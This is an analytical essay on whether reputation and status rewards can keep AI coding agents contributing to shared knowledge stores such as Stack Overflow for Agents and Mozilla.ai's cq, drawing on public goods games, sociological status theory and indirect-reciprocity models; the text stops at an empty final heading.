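# Can reputation rewards sustain collective goods among AI agents without outside enforcement?

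## Free riding, status and reputation

A collective good benefits all members of a group, whether or not they helped to produce it. Examples include a clean river and a wage agreement that a strike wins for a whole workforce. Each member can do better by free riding, or taking the benefit without contributing, but if all members do this, the group goes without the good. Governments and firms commonly address this problem with payments and penalties. Sociologists have described another solution that groups seem to supply themselves, in which members who make sacrifices for the group gain respect and deference from the rest, and this reward keeps them contributing.

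That account is about people, who care what others think of them. AI agents now depend on common resources too, but they may not care what others think. We don't yet know how much of the account applies to them, and since 2026 the question has been a practical one.

### A knowledge store that someone has to fill

On 10 June 2026 the question-and-answer company Stack Overflow opened a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a store of programming knowledge for coding agents. These are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, often with tools and a memory. Stack Overflow (2026) hoped to end wasted work. For example, an agent in San Francisco may spend twenty minutes on a bug that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier, and the solution is lost when the London session closes. The company wants agents to search the store first, draft a post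 when they solve something it lacks, and report back after trying someone else's fix. The service was still running in early December, when a podcast episode, PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, discussed how its trust scores work.

Agents that use Stack Overflow are in a shared deployment, a setting in which agents of one or several operators (the people or organisations that run them) use the same platform, resource or joint task. Stack Overflow asks agents to search, draft posts and test strangers' fixes. Only searching saves the operator anything straight away. Drafting and testing use computing time, and drafts also take up some of a human reviewer's attention.

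The imbalance is easier to see in a second project, an open store called cq that the engineer Peter Wilson planned for the company Mozilla.ai in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (2026). An agent connected to cq has separate commands for querying the store, proposing an entry and confirming someone else's. In Wilson's illustration, retrieving one warning about a payment service saves an agent about 12,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes, and that operators usually pay for) and four minutes of work. Those figures are invented, but such a warning would surely save some tokens and time. Nothing in the design stops an operator from letting an agent query all day while dismissing every entry it proposes. The operator can also benefit from the agent's own discoveries without sharing them, because cq keeps them in a private local store for the next session, so a public entry is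 worth very little to the operator who pays for it.

Wilson lists as one of the plan's open problems why commercial operators would contribute to a commons that helps their competitors. The first hosted version did not test this, because only Mozilla.ai's own staff could add to the public store, though any agent could query it for free. Mozilla.ai's launch post, *cq exchange*, describes this arrangement and concedes that a store filled this way cannot stay relevant.

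### The public goods game

Economists study the problem with a simple experiment, the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used the standard form of the game to test language-model agents. In it a player's payoff is

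payoff = (e − c) + m × C / N

where e is the sum each player starts with, c is what this player gives, C is what all players give together, N is the number of players and m is the multiplier. The multiplier has to lie between 1 and N. Below 1, giving would destroy value. Above N, a gift would pay for itself and there would be no dilemma.

Five players each have 10 units, and whatever they contribute is doubled and split equally among all five. A player who gives all 10 produces 20 for the group but gets 4 back, which leaves them 6 units worse off than if they had given nothing. The table shows what one player ends up with, depending on how many of the other four give everything they have.

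| Others who give 10 | Player gives 10 | Player keeps 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 |

Each player leaves with 20 if everyone gives and 10 if nobody does. All five players therefore prefer universal giving to universal withholding, but in every row, keeping the money leaves a player 6 better off than giving it. Universal withholding is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

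A mechanism that sustains contributions can tolerate some free riding, provided that enough members keep giving. In the table, when three members give, each of them receives 12 units, more than the 10 they would have had if nobody gave, even though the two free riders receive 22 each. When only two give, each of them receives 8, less than if nobody had given.

Real collective goods are more complicated than the game. The sociologist Robb Willer, in *A Status Theory of Collective Action*, distinguishes two reasons people don't contribute: the temptation to free ride and the fear that their own contribution will make no difference. The game includes only the temptation, since every unit given adds the same amount to the pool. An operator looking at a store of many thousands of entries may well feel both. Some collective goods, such as fisheries, can also be used up. People contribute to these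 by taking less, but the conflict between individual and collective interests is the same.

Wilson's answers to the incentive problem look uneven in light of the game. One is that better general-purpose agents benefit the entire market. That may be true, but free riders also want the store to exist, so the shared benefit gives no single operator a reason to contribute. Wilson's other main argument, that companies already build on Linux and contribute to shared software libraries, is stronger because that commons did get built. Even so, Wilson grants that firms may be less willing to share fresh operational knowledge than code.

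The equilibrium is also a poor forecast of what any particular agent will do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put seven copies of a model in a group, gave each 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep, and left goals and norms out of the instructions. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while agents running on o1-mini contributed 5.4. Both models are now old. The agents could also join a group whose members rewarded and fined one another, so these averages do not measure unprompted generosity. But they show that agents with identical payoffs, and so the same incentive to free ride, can behave very differently.

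### Paying people to contribute

The best-known remedy for free riding is selective incentives, which the economist Mancur Olson proposed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). These are rewards that go only to contributors, or punishments that fall only on free riders. Willer's examples include the tote bags that public television stations send to donors and the prosecution of people who do not pay their taxes. But somebody has to reward the contributors or punish the free riders, and that work is itself a collective good. Leaving it to others is called second-order free riding.

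The five-player game shows how it arises. When one player gives 10 units, the giver loses 6 and the other four gain 4 each. If each of the four paid the giver slightly more than 1.5 units, the gift would be worthwhile for the giver, and the four would still come out almost 2.5 ahead. Yet any one of them who leaves the payment to the other three keeps the full 4.

Olson remarked that people also act to win prestige, respect and friendship. Willer builds on this by treating status as a selective incentive that group members can hand out with little sacrifice.

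### Status is not the same as a score

Status is a group member's relative rank in respect, honour and deference. Willer stresses that rank is scarce by nature. Even if every member contributes heavily, some still stand near the bottom.

Reputation is what others believe, or a record shows, about an agent's past conduct. An agent can have a reputation without anyone respecting it. A credit file is a reputation, and so is a database record that nobody reads. Status can also exist without a good record. The research that Willer draws on found that race, gender and particular skills all affect a person's standing in a group.

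A good reputation usually brings people benefits they want, which gives them a reason to contribute. For agents, a reputation can bring a benefit without providing that reason. Stack Overflow's announcement shows the profile of an agent called JonnyFive, with a badge marking it as an agent and, below that, the name and reputation score (101) of the user who registered it. If other agents become more willing to try JonnyFive's fixes when they see that score, the score has brought a benefit. But it gives JonnyFive no reason to post more fixes unless JonnyFive, or whoever writes its instructions, wants them to be tried. If other agents also ignore the score, it may have no effect on anyone, even if it is accurate.

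The score in the picture deliberately belongs to a human being. Stack Overflow ties an agent's contributions and accuracy to its owner's existing standing on the site. Wilson's plan similarly places accountability with the organisations that deploy agents and the people in them. Both designs can therefore draw on ordinary human motives. For example, a developer who enjoys being well regarded may tell an agent to test more fixes, which would improve the store. But in that case the developer is responding to esteem and using the agent as a tool. It is much less certain whether an agent's own choices change with how other agents regard it.

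### What counts as outside enforcement

External enforcement means that a party outside the group, such as an operator, a platform or a court, gives rewards or imposes penalties. An example would be Stack Overflow suspending every agent that searched the store but never posted. It would not be external enforcement if the other agents decided for themselves to stop answering those agents' questions.

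A platform that records who did what but imposes no penalty falls between these cases. It seems right to draw the line at who imposes the consequences. A platform that only publishes scores is then not an outside enforcer, because any consequence for a free rider has to come from the other members. The platform is still not neutral, because someone has to decide what the score counts. Stack Overflow decided that agents earn reputation by verifying posts, not by writing them. This choice will steer any agent that cares about its score, even without rewards or fines from the company.

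Wilson's plan relies on outside enforcement for one penalty. Reviewers would lose reputation, and with it the privilege of reviewing, if other users kept flagging entries they had approved. The group provides the evidence, but the platform takes the privilege away.

Human approval of posts is another form of external control. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that publication requires review and approval. Stack Overflow's announcement describes a looser arrangement, in which an instruction tells the agent to show its draft to its human before publishing. Either arrangement can keep out a bad post, but neither can get a good one written. The announcement presents reputation mainly as protection against invented fixes and gives much less explanation of why an operator would pay for contributions. InfoQ expected incentives to be among developers' main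 practical questions.

### The five links

The claim that status can sustain a collective good consists of several smaller claims, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

The process starts when a member gives up some of its own resources for something the whole group uses, as when an agent writes up a fix. Others then have to notice the contribution and think better of the contributor for it. Willer argues that people in human groups are judging group motivation, meaning how much a member seems to value the group's interests relative to their own. Among agents, a vote or a trust score may take the place of any such opinion.

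The judgement then has to lead those others to benefit the giver, such as through readier help, more influence or a larger share of something. In the five-player game, these benefits would have to be worth more than 6 units to outweigh the giver's loss.

The contributor must then want the benefits. People mostly do, so the account can nearly take this for granted in humans. An AI agent wants them only if its training, instructions or current task gives them some value. It might value help with a difficult job but not admiration.

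The last link in the chain is that an agent contributes again because its earlier contribution benefited it. A steady flow of posts is not evidence that the chain is working, since an agent instructed to post every fix it finds will keep posting whatever the others think of it. The evidence would be an agent that contributes more when recognition benefits it and less when it does not.

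## How human groups repay contribution with status

In Willer's theory, status begins with other members' estimate of a contributor's group motivation. They base this estimate on how much the contributor gave up and how much the group benefited. Someone who gives away something they don't need reveals little about their priorities, and a painful sacrifice that helps nobody does not look like concern for the group.

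A contribution of a given size helps the group equally whoever makes it, but it is a greater sacrifice for a member if it takes a larger share of their resources. Suppose two workers each pay $50 into a strike fund, one from savings of $100 and the other from savings of $5,000. The fund gains the same from both, but the poorer worker appears to care more about the strike.

A sacrifice is persuasive because a selfish person would be reluctant to make one, but could more easily claim to be generous. In an unpublished study, Willer asked participants how much they would believe someone who claimed to be intelligent, rude, generous and so on. They were least willing to believe claims of generosity, and they least trusted the people who made them.

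The circumstances of a gift also affect how people judge the giver. Observers think more highly of donors who meant to stay anonymous. They give nobody extra respect for paying taxes, because people may pay out of fear of prosecution rather than public spirit. External enforcement can therefore weaken the status reward even while it raises contributions, because observers can't tell who would have given anyway.

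Members gain status when they seem motivated to help the group, and Willer expects status to bring them more influence, more cooperation and more valuable gifts. A selfish person might contribute just to get these benefits, and Willer accepts that such calculation may explain a good deal. But Willer denies that the group is exchanging approval for resources. On this account, people respect contributors because they see concern for the group as a merit. Respect then leads contributors to identify with the group and value its interests more, so they give more out of concern for the group rather than to repay the respect.

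This claim about motivation helps explain why people give more when others are watching, yet also donate anonymously and tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Calculating the benefit to one's reputation explains the effect of an audience, but not the anonymous donations. Willer argues that people learn to be generous. They may first give out of conviction, and the respect they receive then reinforces the habit, even if they do not consciously plan to earn more of it. Status can therefore be a selective incentive in Willer's theory even though contributors do not give in exchange for it.

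Once the rewards end, a calculating contributor should stop giving immediately, whereas someone who has come to care about the group should continue for at least a while.

### From sacrifice to benefits

Willer's *Groups Reward Individual Sacrifice* (2009) tests the theory in four laboratory studies. In Study 1, participants played a public goods game in groups of six and then dealt with the other players individually. According to Willer's *Dissertation abstract* (2007), they rated higher contributors as more group motivated and higher in status, cooperated with them more, and let them have more influence in a task. They also gave higher contributors more in a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money between two players.

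These participants had profited from the high contributors' generosity, so they might just have been returning a favour. In Study 2, Willer therefore used observers who had gained nothing from the contributions. These observers also rated high contributors as higher in status, cooperated with them more and gave them larger gifts. Since they had no favour to return, their behaviour looks more like indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others.

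In Study 3, Willer kept the amount contributed constant and varied its share of the contributor's resources. Participants rated contributors who gave a larger share higher in group motivation and status. The group received the same amount either way, so its gain cannot explain the difference. The result also counts against the idea that people admire generosity as a display of wealth, because the same amount would be a smaller share of a richer person's resources.

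The three studies leave some doubt about what the audience admires. Willer found that perceived group motivation statistically accounted for contributors' gains in status. But people with a good general opinion of a contributor may rate that person highly on both motivation and status, so the two ratings would rise together even if perceived motivation didn't raise status. The contributor would benefit either way.

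*The Selfish Hero* reports a separate experiment with 24 groups of three. In each group, one member was secretly working for the experimenters, while the other two believed they were in a study of group decisions. The group's success depended on the first member's willingness to endure pain and inconvenience. The other two judged this ordeal a greater burden than their own experience, and they gave that person more money and higher status.

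Neither result shows that sacrifice pays overall. A high contributor can receive larger gifts than a free rider and still end up poorer.

Groups also seem to care about who benefits. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) described experiments in which people gained respect by sharing resources with members of their own group. Those who also shared with outsiders had less prestige than those who gave only to their own group. People may therefore earn less status for contributing to a good that anyone can use, even though it helps more people.

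### Why people want status

People might want status only for the influence and gifts it brings. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler tested this in *Status as a Valued Resource* by offering students recognition that had no further use.

The students played in groups of four, and each received 30 cards. They first chose how many cards to send to the experimenter, who mixed the group's cards together and drew one to pick a winner. Only the winner could go on to a lottery for $20, and the chance of winning that lottery depended on how many cards the winner had kept. If a player sends x cards and the other three send S between them, the player's chance of getting the money is

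chance of $20 = x / (x + S) × (30 − x) / 30

Sending more cards raises the chance of reaching the lottery but lowers the chance of winning it. For players who care only about money, the formula gives an equilibrium of about 13 cards each.

In one version, 44 students played the game as described. In the other, 36 students heard beforehand that the experimenter would announce the winner of the draw and encourage the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. Students sent an average of 16.09 cards without the announcement and 17.72 with it. If all four players send the average, each player's expected earnings are about $2.32 in the first version and $2.05 in the second. The students in the second version were giving up about 27 cents each for a chance of being congratulated by people they would not play with again.

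That is fairly thin evidence that people value recognition for itself. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold, and it came entirely from the men, whose average rose from 16.68 to 19.70 cards while the women's hardly moved. Huberman and colleagues could not tell whether women cared less about status in general or just about this form of it. One of the four women who won the draw said she had felt a bit embarrassed. Applause for winning a lucky draw is also quite different from respect for helping a group.

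*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed research from several fields and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental and does not merely derive from the need to belong. It defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. People's self-esteem, well-being and mental and physical health all appeared to depend on status. People also watch for changes in their standing, prefer settings where they rank higher and react strongly to threats to their rank. The review found the desire for status across cultures, ages, personalities and both genders, which suggests that the card game's result for women reflects their response to applause more than their desire for status.

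Willer predicts that people will value respect more when it comes from a larger audience, from people of high standing, or from people whom they like and expect to meet again. Willer also knew of no evidence that the desire for status fades as a person gains more of it, the way the desire for money tends to. If it doesn't fade, a group could keep rewarding its best contributors with respect without having to increase the reward.

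### What praise does to later giving

The theory's most distinctive claim is that respect makes people contribute more. In Study 4, Willer found that participants who received positive feedback about their status later gave more than those who did not. They also identified more with the group and saw it as more united. They reported being more motivated to help the group, and this accounted for the extra giving, as the theory requires.

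A larger experiment supports part of this claim and conflicts with another part. In *The Enforcement of Moral Boundaries Promotes Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior in Groups*, Simpson, Willer and Harrell (2017) had 54 groups of four strangers play nine rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 20 units a round. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the four players, so a giver got back half of each unit contributed. After every round, all the players could see each member's contribution.

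In 15 groups, players could then rate one another's behaviour from −3 (very immoral) to +3 (very moral), at no cost and with no effect on earnings. In 26 groups, players could instead spend up to three units on each other member, and each unit spent raised or lowered that member's earnings by three. Players in the 13 control groups could do neither.

Players who knew that moral ratings would follow contributed 49% more than the control players in the first round, before any ratings were given. Contributions then declined in the control groups. By the final round, the rating groups and the groups with fines and rewards were both contributing more than twice as much as the controls, with no statistically significant difference between ratings and money. The rating groups earned 28% more than the controls, while the groups with fines and rewards did not earn significantly more after paying for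 them. Players often retaliated against a fine, but Simpson and colleagues found no such tendency after moral criticism.

The players then played one more round, knowing that nobody could judge or pay anyone afterwards. Members of the former rating groups still gave 83% more than the controls. The ratings may have made people care more about the group, although a single round cannot rule out habit.

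In a pilot experiment, Simpson and colleagues compared ratings of morality with ratings of competence, and only the moral ratings raised contributions. They also cite earlier experiments with less specific signals, in which smiling and frowning faces did not increase giving and the effect of disapproval points soon faded.

Players tended to give more in the round after they were criticized or fined, and less after they were praised or rewarded. For each additional point in the average score a player received, the change in that player's contribution was 0.62 units lower. This effect is small relative to 20 units, but it goes against the theory that respect encourages giving. Simpson and colleagues controlled for players' earlier contributions, so the pattern is not just due to generous players having no room to increase.

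The ratings were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between praised and criticised players may explain the result. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people avoid blame than that they work for praise. Willer's comment on the experiment, quoted in *Moral judgment effective in encouraging cooperation, professor finds* (Kelliher, 2017), also emphasises blame: "just knowing that you could be criticized keeps cooperation going."

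Praise did better in a field experiment on Wikipedia. Editors can post an award called a barnstar on one another's user pages. It is free to give and brings no immediate material benefit. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, randomly selected 200 editors from the most active 1%, excluding anyone who already had a barnstar or held special administrative powers. They gave barnstars to 100 of these at random and followed all 200 for 90 days.

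Both groups slowed down, but the editors with barnstars slowed down less. Restivo and van de Rijt put the difference in median productivity at 60%. They report medians of 2.94 times the editor's total for the 30 days before the experiment in the barnstar group and 2.21 times in the control group. These medians give a 60% difference if both include those 30 days, since subtracting them leaves 1.94 and 1.21. On that reading, the median editor with a barnstar kept up about 65% of their previous pace and the median control editor about 40%. Nineteen of the 200 editors stopped editing articles altogether, and only five of those had received the award.

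This is stronger evidence than the pattern of ratings in the laboratory because editors received barnstars at random. But those editors were already contributing heavily, so the result cannot show whether an award would turn a free rider into a contributor. Besides flattering editors, a barnstar is a sign that somebody found their work useful, which could ease the fear that their contributions make no difference.

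The awards also led to more awards from other users. Twelve of the 100 editors given barnstars later received more, compared with two in the control group. Those twelve had been no more productive than the rest of the award group, so Restivo and van de Rijt attributed the extra awards to prestige. If they are right, recognition can grow without contributions growing to match, and a newcomer may find it hard to tell whether an editor with many awards contributed heavily or was lucky.

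High standing may even make people less generous. *Does social status affect generosity?* (2016) summarises six studies by Hays and Blader, in which high-status people who felt worthy of their rank gave less, while those who felt unworthy gave more. This complicates Willer's account, because people who earn status through sacrifice have an unusually good reason to feel worthy of it. Recognition may encourage people while they are establishing themselves but lose its effect once they feel secure. Willer notes that the long-run effects of the cycle still need empirical study.

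### Competition for rank

Because status is relative, Willer expects it to vary about as much within a group of generous people as within a group of misers. If low rank discourages the members at the bottom, the group may split over time into respected members who give more and more and others who stop contributing.

The collective good can survive a split if enough members keep giving. Willer suggests that when free riders leave a group, the remaining members fall in the ranking and may work harder to regain their position. This is conjecture, and it seems just as possible that some of them would leave too.

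The objection is weaker if people care more about respect than about rank. A group has only one top place, but its members can respect everyone who helps. The definition in Anderson and colleagues refers to respect, admiration and deference and does not require a ranking. Similarly, giving one editor a barnstar takes nothing from the others, although the award would lose some of its distinction if everybody had one.

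Kilduff, Willer and Anderson reported in *Hierarchy and Its Discontents* (2016) that disagreements over status led group members to withdraw contributions and lowered the group's performance. Willer cites research in which people who overestimated their own standing lost favour with their group. This gives members a reason to keep their claims modest, which offers groups some defence against such disagreements.

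*Status Hierarchies and the Organization of Collective Action* (2012) argues that a settled ranking can help a group produce larger public goods by coordinating how much members contribute and when. The evidence for this came partly from a preliminary experiment. A settled ranking can also be unfair, because it need not reflect who has given most. Flynn and Xu describe research in which members' expectations of one another determined who got the chance to perform and whose performance was rewarded. Someone the group underrates may therefore get few chances to prove it wrong.

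*Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006) found that the most altruistic members of a group gained the highest status when contributions were public. The paper's explanation, called the competitive altruism hypothesis, is that people try to outdo one another in generosity because it makes them more attractive to others.

Competitive altruism can fund a collective good as well as sincere concern can, as long as giving that looks generous also helps the group. Van Vugt and Hardy tested cases where it doesn't help in two later experiments with goods that required a minimum total contribution. People gave more in public than in private even when the group had already secured the good or had no chance of securing it. The extra money achieved nothing for the group, but the donors appeared to gain status and prestige.

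This directly challenges Willer's claim that a sacrifice must help the group to earn respect. Willer could reply that a useless gift still suggests a willingness to make useful ones. But if observers reward the gift regardless of its result, status will encourage people to keep giving without ensuring that they give what the group needs.

More publicity does not necessarily solve the problem. Willer considers a searchable public database of Americans' charitable donations. It might encourage giving by making donations visible, but it could also make them look like self-promotion. Some donors might then switch to unlisted charities to seem sincere.

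### Esteem and information

Much of this evidence does not depend on whether the contributor cares about esteem. In Willer's first three studies, participants based their ratings and gifts on what someone had done, not on what that person wanted. They mainly needed to know how much the person had given and what share of the person's resources that was.

In ordinary life, information about who is generous has to spread from person to person. People have a reason to keep it to themselves, since they can then seek out generous partners before others do. Yet they gossip freely about who is selfish and who is not. Willer suggests that gossip lets them show off their connections and warns others that exploiting them would have bad consequences. Willer also holds that people update their opinions of one another automatically, so granting status takes no deliberate effort.

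Information can also explain some of the benefits. A player may cooperate with a known contributor just because they expect cooperation in return, which doesn't require respect. Gifts in the dictator game are harder to explain this way, because the giver gets nothing back. Givers seem to give because they feel the contributor deserves something.

The need for esteem matters most on the contributor's side. Influence, cooperation and money are useful to anyone with aims of their own, even someone indifferent to admiration. Moral ratings from anonymous strangers and applause after a card game are of no use to such a person. Willer's claim that respect increases group motivation also applies only to people who care about respect. A contributor who doesn't care about it is left with the calculation that Willer considers incomplete.

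The control groups of Simpson and colleagues suggest that information alone does little to sustain giving. Every player could see who had contributed, but giving still declined. Players had no way to reward a particular contributor or refuse help to a particular free rider. For members who do not care about esteem, the record has to affect something else they want. Others must be able to give or withhold help based on the record, and these members must expect enough future dealings for that help to be worth more to them than what they contribute.

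## When a reputation makes contribution pay

Game theorists have worked out when a self-interested agent gains more from a good reputation than it gives up to earn it. Most of their results concern a simpler case than a collective good, in which one agent at a time decides whether to help another.

### The donation game

In the donation game, a donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. If b is 3 and c is 1, agents who always help one another each gain 2 from giving once and receiving once, but in any single round the donor does better by refusing.

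*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models self-interested language-model agents with a repeated version of the game. The agents are paired at random in each round and never meet the same partner twice. An agent that is the donor in one round is a recipient in the next. Recipients can't repay their donors, so any return has to come from another agent, through indirect reciprocity.

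The result depends on how much the agents value later rounds. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth γ now, where γ is the discount factor. A continuation probability discounts later payoffs in the same way. If there is a 90% chance of another round, a benefit of 3 in that round is worth 2.7 on average.

Suppose everyone can see all past conduct, and every donor helps as long as nobody has ever refused. A single refusal ends all help for good. A donor who helps now pays c, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The total is

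−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. Helping is at least as good as refusing if γb is at least c, which means

γ ≥ c / b

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the discount factor must be at least one third for helping to be worthwhile. At 0.9, a donor who helps can expect a total net benefit of about 8.9. At 0.2, the total is about −0.4, so the donor refuses.

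The derivation requires only that the agent wants b and expects to lose b later if it refuses now, so it does not depend on respect or gratitude.

### Three ways for help to disappear

If the agents know which round is the last, the donors in that round gain nothing from a good record, so they refuse to help. Everyone can foresee this, so conduct in the second-to-last round can't affect who gets help in the last one, and the donors refuse then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that refusing in every round is then the only equilibrium in which no agent could gain by changing its choice at any point, even if the game is long and the record is perfect.

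In the experiment by Simpson and colleagues, players from the rating groups kept giving even in a final round that nobody could judge. Agents that reason strictly from payoffs would keep giving only if the end of the game were uncertain. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this uncertainty crucial for cooperation between rational players who meet repeatedly. It matters just as much when partners change.

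Help also disappears when only the recipient sees what the donor did and the two never meet again. Nobody who could reward the donor knows what it did, so refusing saves c and has no later consequences, however much the donor values the future.

Reports can make up for this. Zhu and colleagues argue that the c/b threshold still applies if each recipient truthfully tells everyone what the donor did. In their model, recipients gain nothing from either lying or telling the truth, because others treat them according to their own conduct as donors. If reporting lowered their payoff even slightly, self-interested recipients would stay silent while still relying on others' reports, which is second-order free riding.

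The third possibility is that no donor consults the record before deciding whether to help. A good record then brings an agent no benefit, and an agent that starts helping on its own loses c each time. Universal refusal therefore remains an equilibrium even when the record is public and the discount factor is high. The c/b condition shows that cooperation can last once agents expect it, but it doesn't explain how that expectation forms.

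### What the record should count

The simplest record is an image score, which goes up when an agent helps and down when it refuses, whoever the recipient is. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) introduced the idea in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* and argued that natural selection can favour indirect reciprocity even if the same two individuals never meet again.

Image scoring discourages donors from punishing defectors. Suppose donors help anyone who helped the last time they were a donor. Ben has just refused a partner with a perfect record, and Ada, whose record is also perfect, must decide whether to help him. If she refuses, she saves 1, but her next donor, Cleo, sees only that Ada's last act was a refusal and withholds a benefit of 3. Ada does better by helping Ben, as would anyone else in her position. Ben therefore loses nothing by having refused.

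The weakness doesn't depend on these numbers. Under image scoring, helping has the same effect on a donor's score whether the recipient is generous or selfish, so if helping one benefits the donor, helping the other does too. A donor who cares only about payoffs therefore has no reason to favor generous recipients, and if no donor favors them, a good score brings no benefit.

One of Zhu and colleagues' strategies has the same problem. In their proof for public reports, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. A donor with a clean record would therefore get a bad report for refusing a known defector, and so would rather help. The result can be saved if donors get no bad report for such refusals. Refusing someone in good standing then still saves c and loses b in the next round, so the threshold is still c/b.

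Theorists have identified eight scoring rules, called the leading eight, that excuse such refusals. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe what the eight have in common. Everyone is in either good or bad standing. Members in good standing help one another and so keep their standing. They can also refuse someone in bad standing without losing standing, but anyone who refuses a member in good standing falls into bad standing. Members in bad standing can regain good standing by helping someone who has it.

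The table compares image scoring with two of the eight, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. It shows the donor's standing after each act.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

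Under either of the leading-eight rules, Ada can refuse to help Ben, save 1 and stay in good standing. Under Stern Judging, helping him would even put her in bad standing. A member in good standing who gives such help loses that standing under four of the leading eight rules and keeps it under the other four.

Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that if play goes on indefinitely and agents do not discount the future, good standing is worth exactly b more than bad standing under rules like the two in the table. This is because an agent is the recipient once, on average, before its next donation brings a new judgement. Helping someone in good standing therefore leaves an agent better off whenever b is greater than c. The eight rules are also evolutionarily stable under this condition, meaning that a few agents who behave differently will do worse than the rest. If judgements are all-or-nothing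 and errors are very rare, the only other rules that stably sustain full cooperation are a set of sixteen that require b to be more than twice c.

Mistakes make the condition stricter. If the record gives the wrong standing with probability μ, Stern Judging is stable only when

b / c > 1 / (1 − 2μ)

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping is worthwhile only if the record is wrong less than a third of the time. Above that error rate, helping changes a donor's standing too rarely to justify its cost. The requirement is stricter still when donors accidentally fail to help or observers mistake refusals for help.

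These rules also need more information. An image score can be a single running total, but the leading eight depend on the recipient's standing at the time, and Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on that standing. People may not keep track of this much. Tewolde and colleagues note that simpler rules seem to describe human behaviour better, and Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people excuse justified refusals. Agents that can look up a long history may find it easier to apply the leading eight, if the history records who asked for help as well as who gave it.

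### Linking help to a collective good

Ada can refuse Ben because she decides who receives her help, but nobody can decide who benefits from a clean river or an open knowledge store. A member who stopped contributing in protest at free riders would hurt the other contributors just as much.

In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), the anthropologists Panchanathan and Boyd showed how a group could get around this. Members first decide whether to contribute to a collective good. They then enter a longer period of mutual aid, in which one randomly chosen member at a time needs help and each of the others can provide it. Free riders still benefit from the collective good, but the other members don't help them when they need it.

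A strategy called Shunner does this. Shunners contribute, and then help only members in good standing. Anyone who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing also falls into bad standing but can recover by helping somebody later.

Write C for the net cost of contributing and w for the continuation probability. In a large group where accidents are rare, a population of Shunners can resist members who neither contribute nor help if

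(b − c) / (1 − w) > C

The left side is the net gain from a round of mutual aid multiplied by the average number of rounds. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, a group has 100 members, and mutual aid lasts 20 rounds on average. Contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5, giving help lowers it by 1, and receiving help raises it by 2. Members who intend to help fail to do so 5% of the time. By their full formula, good standing is then worth about 17.9, more than three times the 5 lost by contributing.

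Shunning also avoids second-order free riding, because a Shunner who refuses a free rider saves c and keeps a good standing.

Accidents even help sustain shunning. If nobody ever failed to help, a population of Shunners would have no one to shun, and members who helped everybody would do just as well. But at any time, accidents have left some members temporarily in bad standing. Shunners do better than indiscriminate helpers because they don't spend c on those members.

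Fowler (2005) objected in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* that the model leaves out agents who contribute and then refuse to help anybody. Fowler showed that cooperation breaks down when such agents enter a simplified version of the model. Under the original rules, though, an agent that refuses to help a member in good standing saves c in that round but can expect to lose b in the next, so refusing leaves it worse off if w is greater than c/b. The objection does apply to any system that records contributions to the collective good but not whether members help others who need it.

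### How likely the next round has to be

In the five-player public goods game, a player who gave everything lost 6 units. Suppose good standing later brings that player help worth 3 in every round, in return for giving help that costs 1. The net gain is 2 per round. If each further round takes place with probability w, the expected gain is

2w + 2w² + 2w³ + … = 2w / (1 − w)

Contributing pays if this is at least 6, so w has to be at least 0.75.

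| Continuation probability | Expected rounds of help | Value of good standing | Value minus the cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 38 | 32 |

Panchanathan and Boyd treat the first round of help as certain, which would lower the threshold to two thirds.

Mutual help alone has an even lower threshold, c/b, which is one third with these numbers. When w is between one third and three quarters, self-interested agents can therefore keep helping one another but have no reason to contribute to the collective good. A platform could have many agents exchanging favours and still have an empty knowledge store.

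The calculation favors contribution by assuming that a single contribution secures good standing for the rest of the game, but a knowledge store needs new entries all the time. If agents had to give up 6 every round to keep a standing worth 2 per round, none of them would contribute. With w at 0.9, each contribution would have to secure good standing for at least four rounds to be worth making.

Others must also be able to withhold the help. Access to cq could not serve as the reward while any agent could query the public store without contributing. Answering an agent's new question or testing its latest fix might work, as long as the agent needs such help often enough for it to be worth more to it than the effort of contributing.

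### What the link can't guarantee

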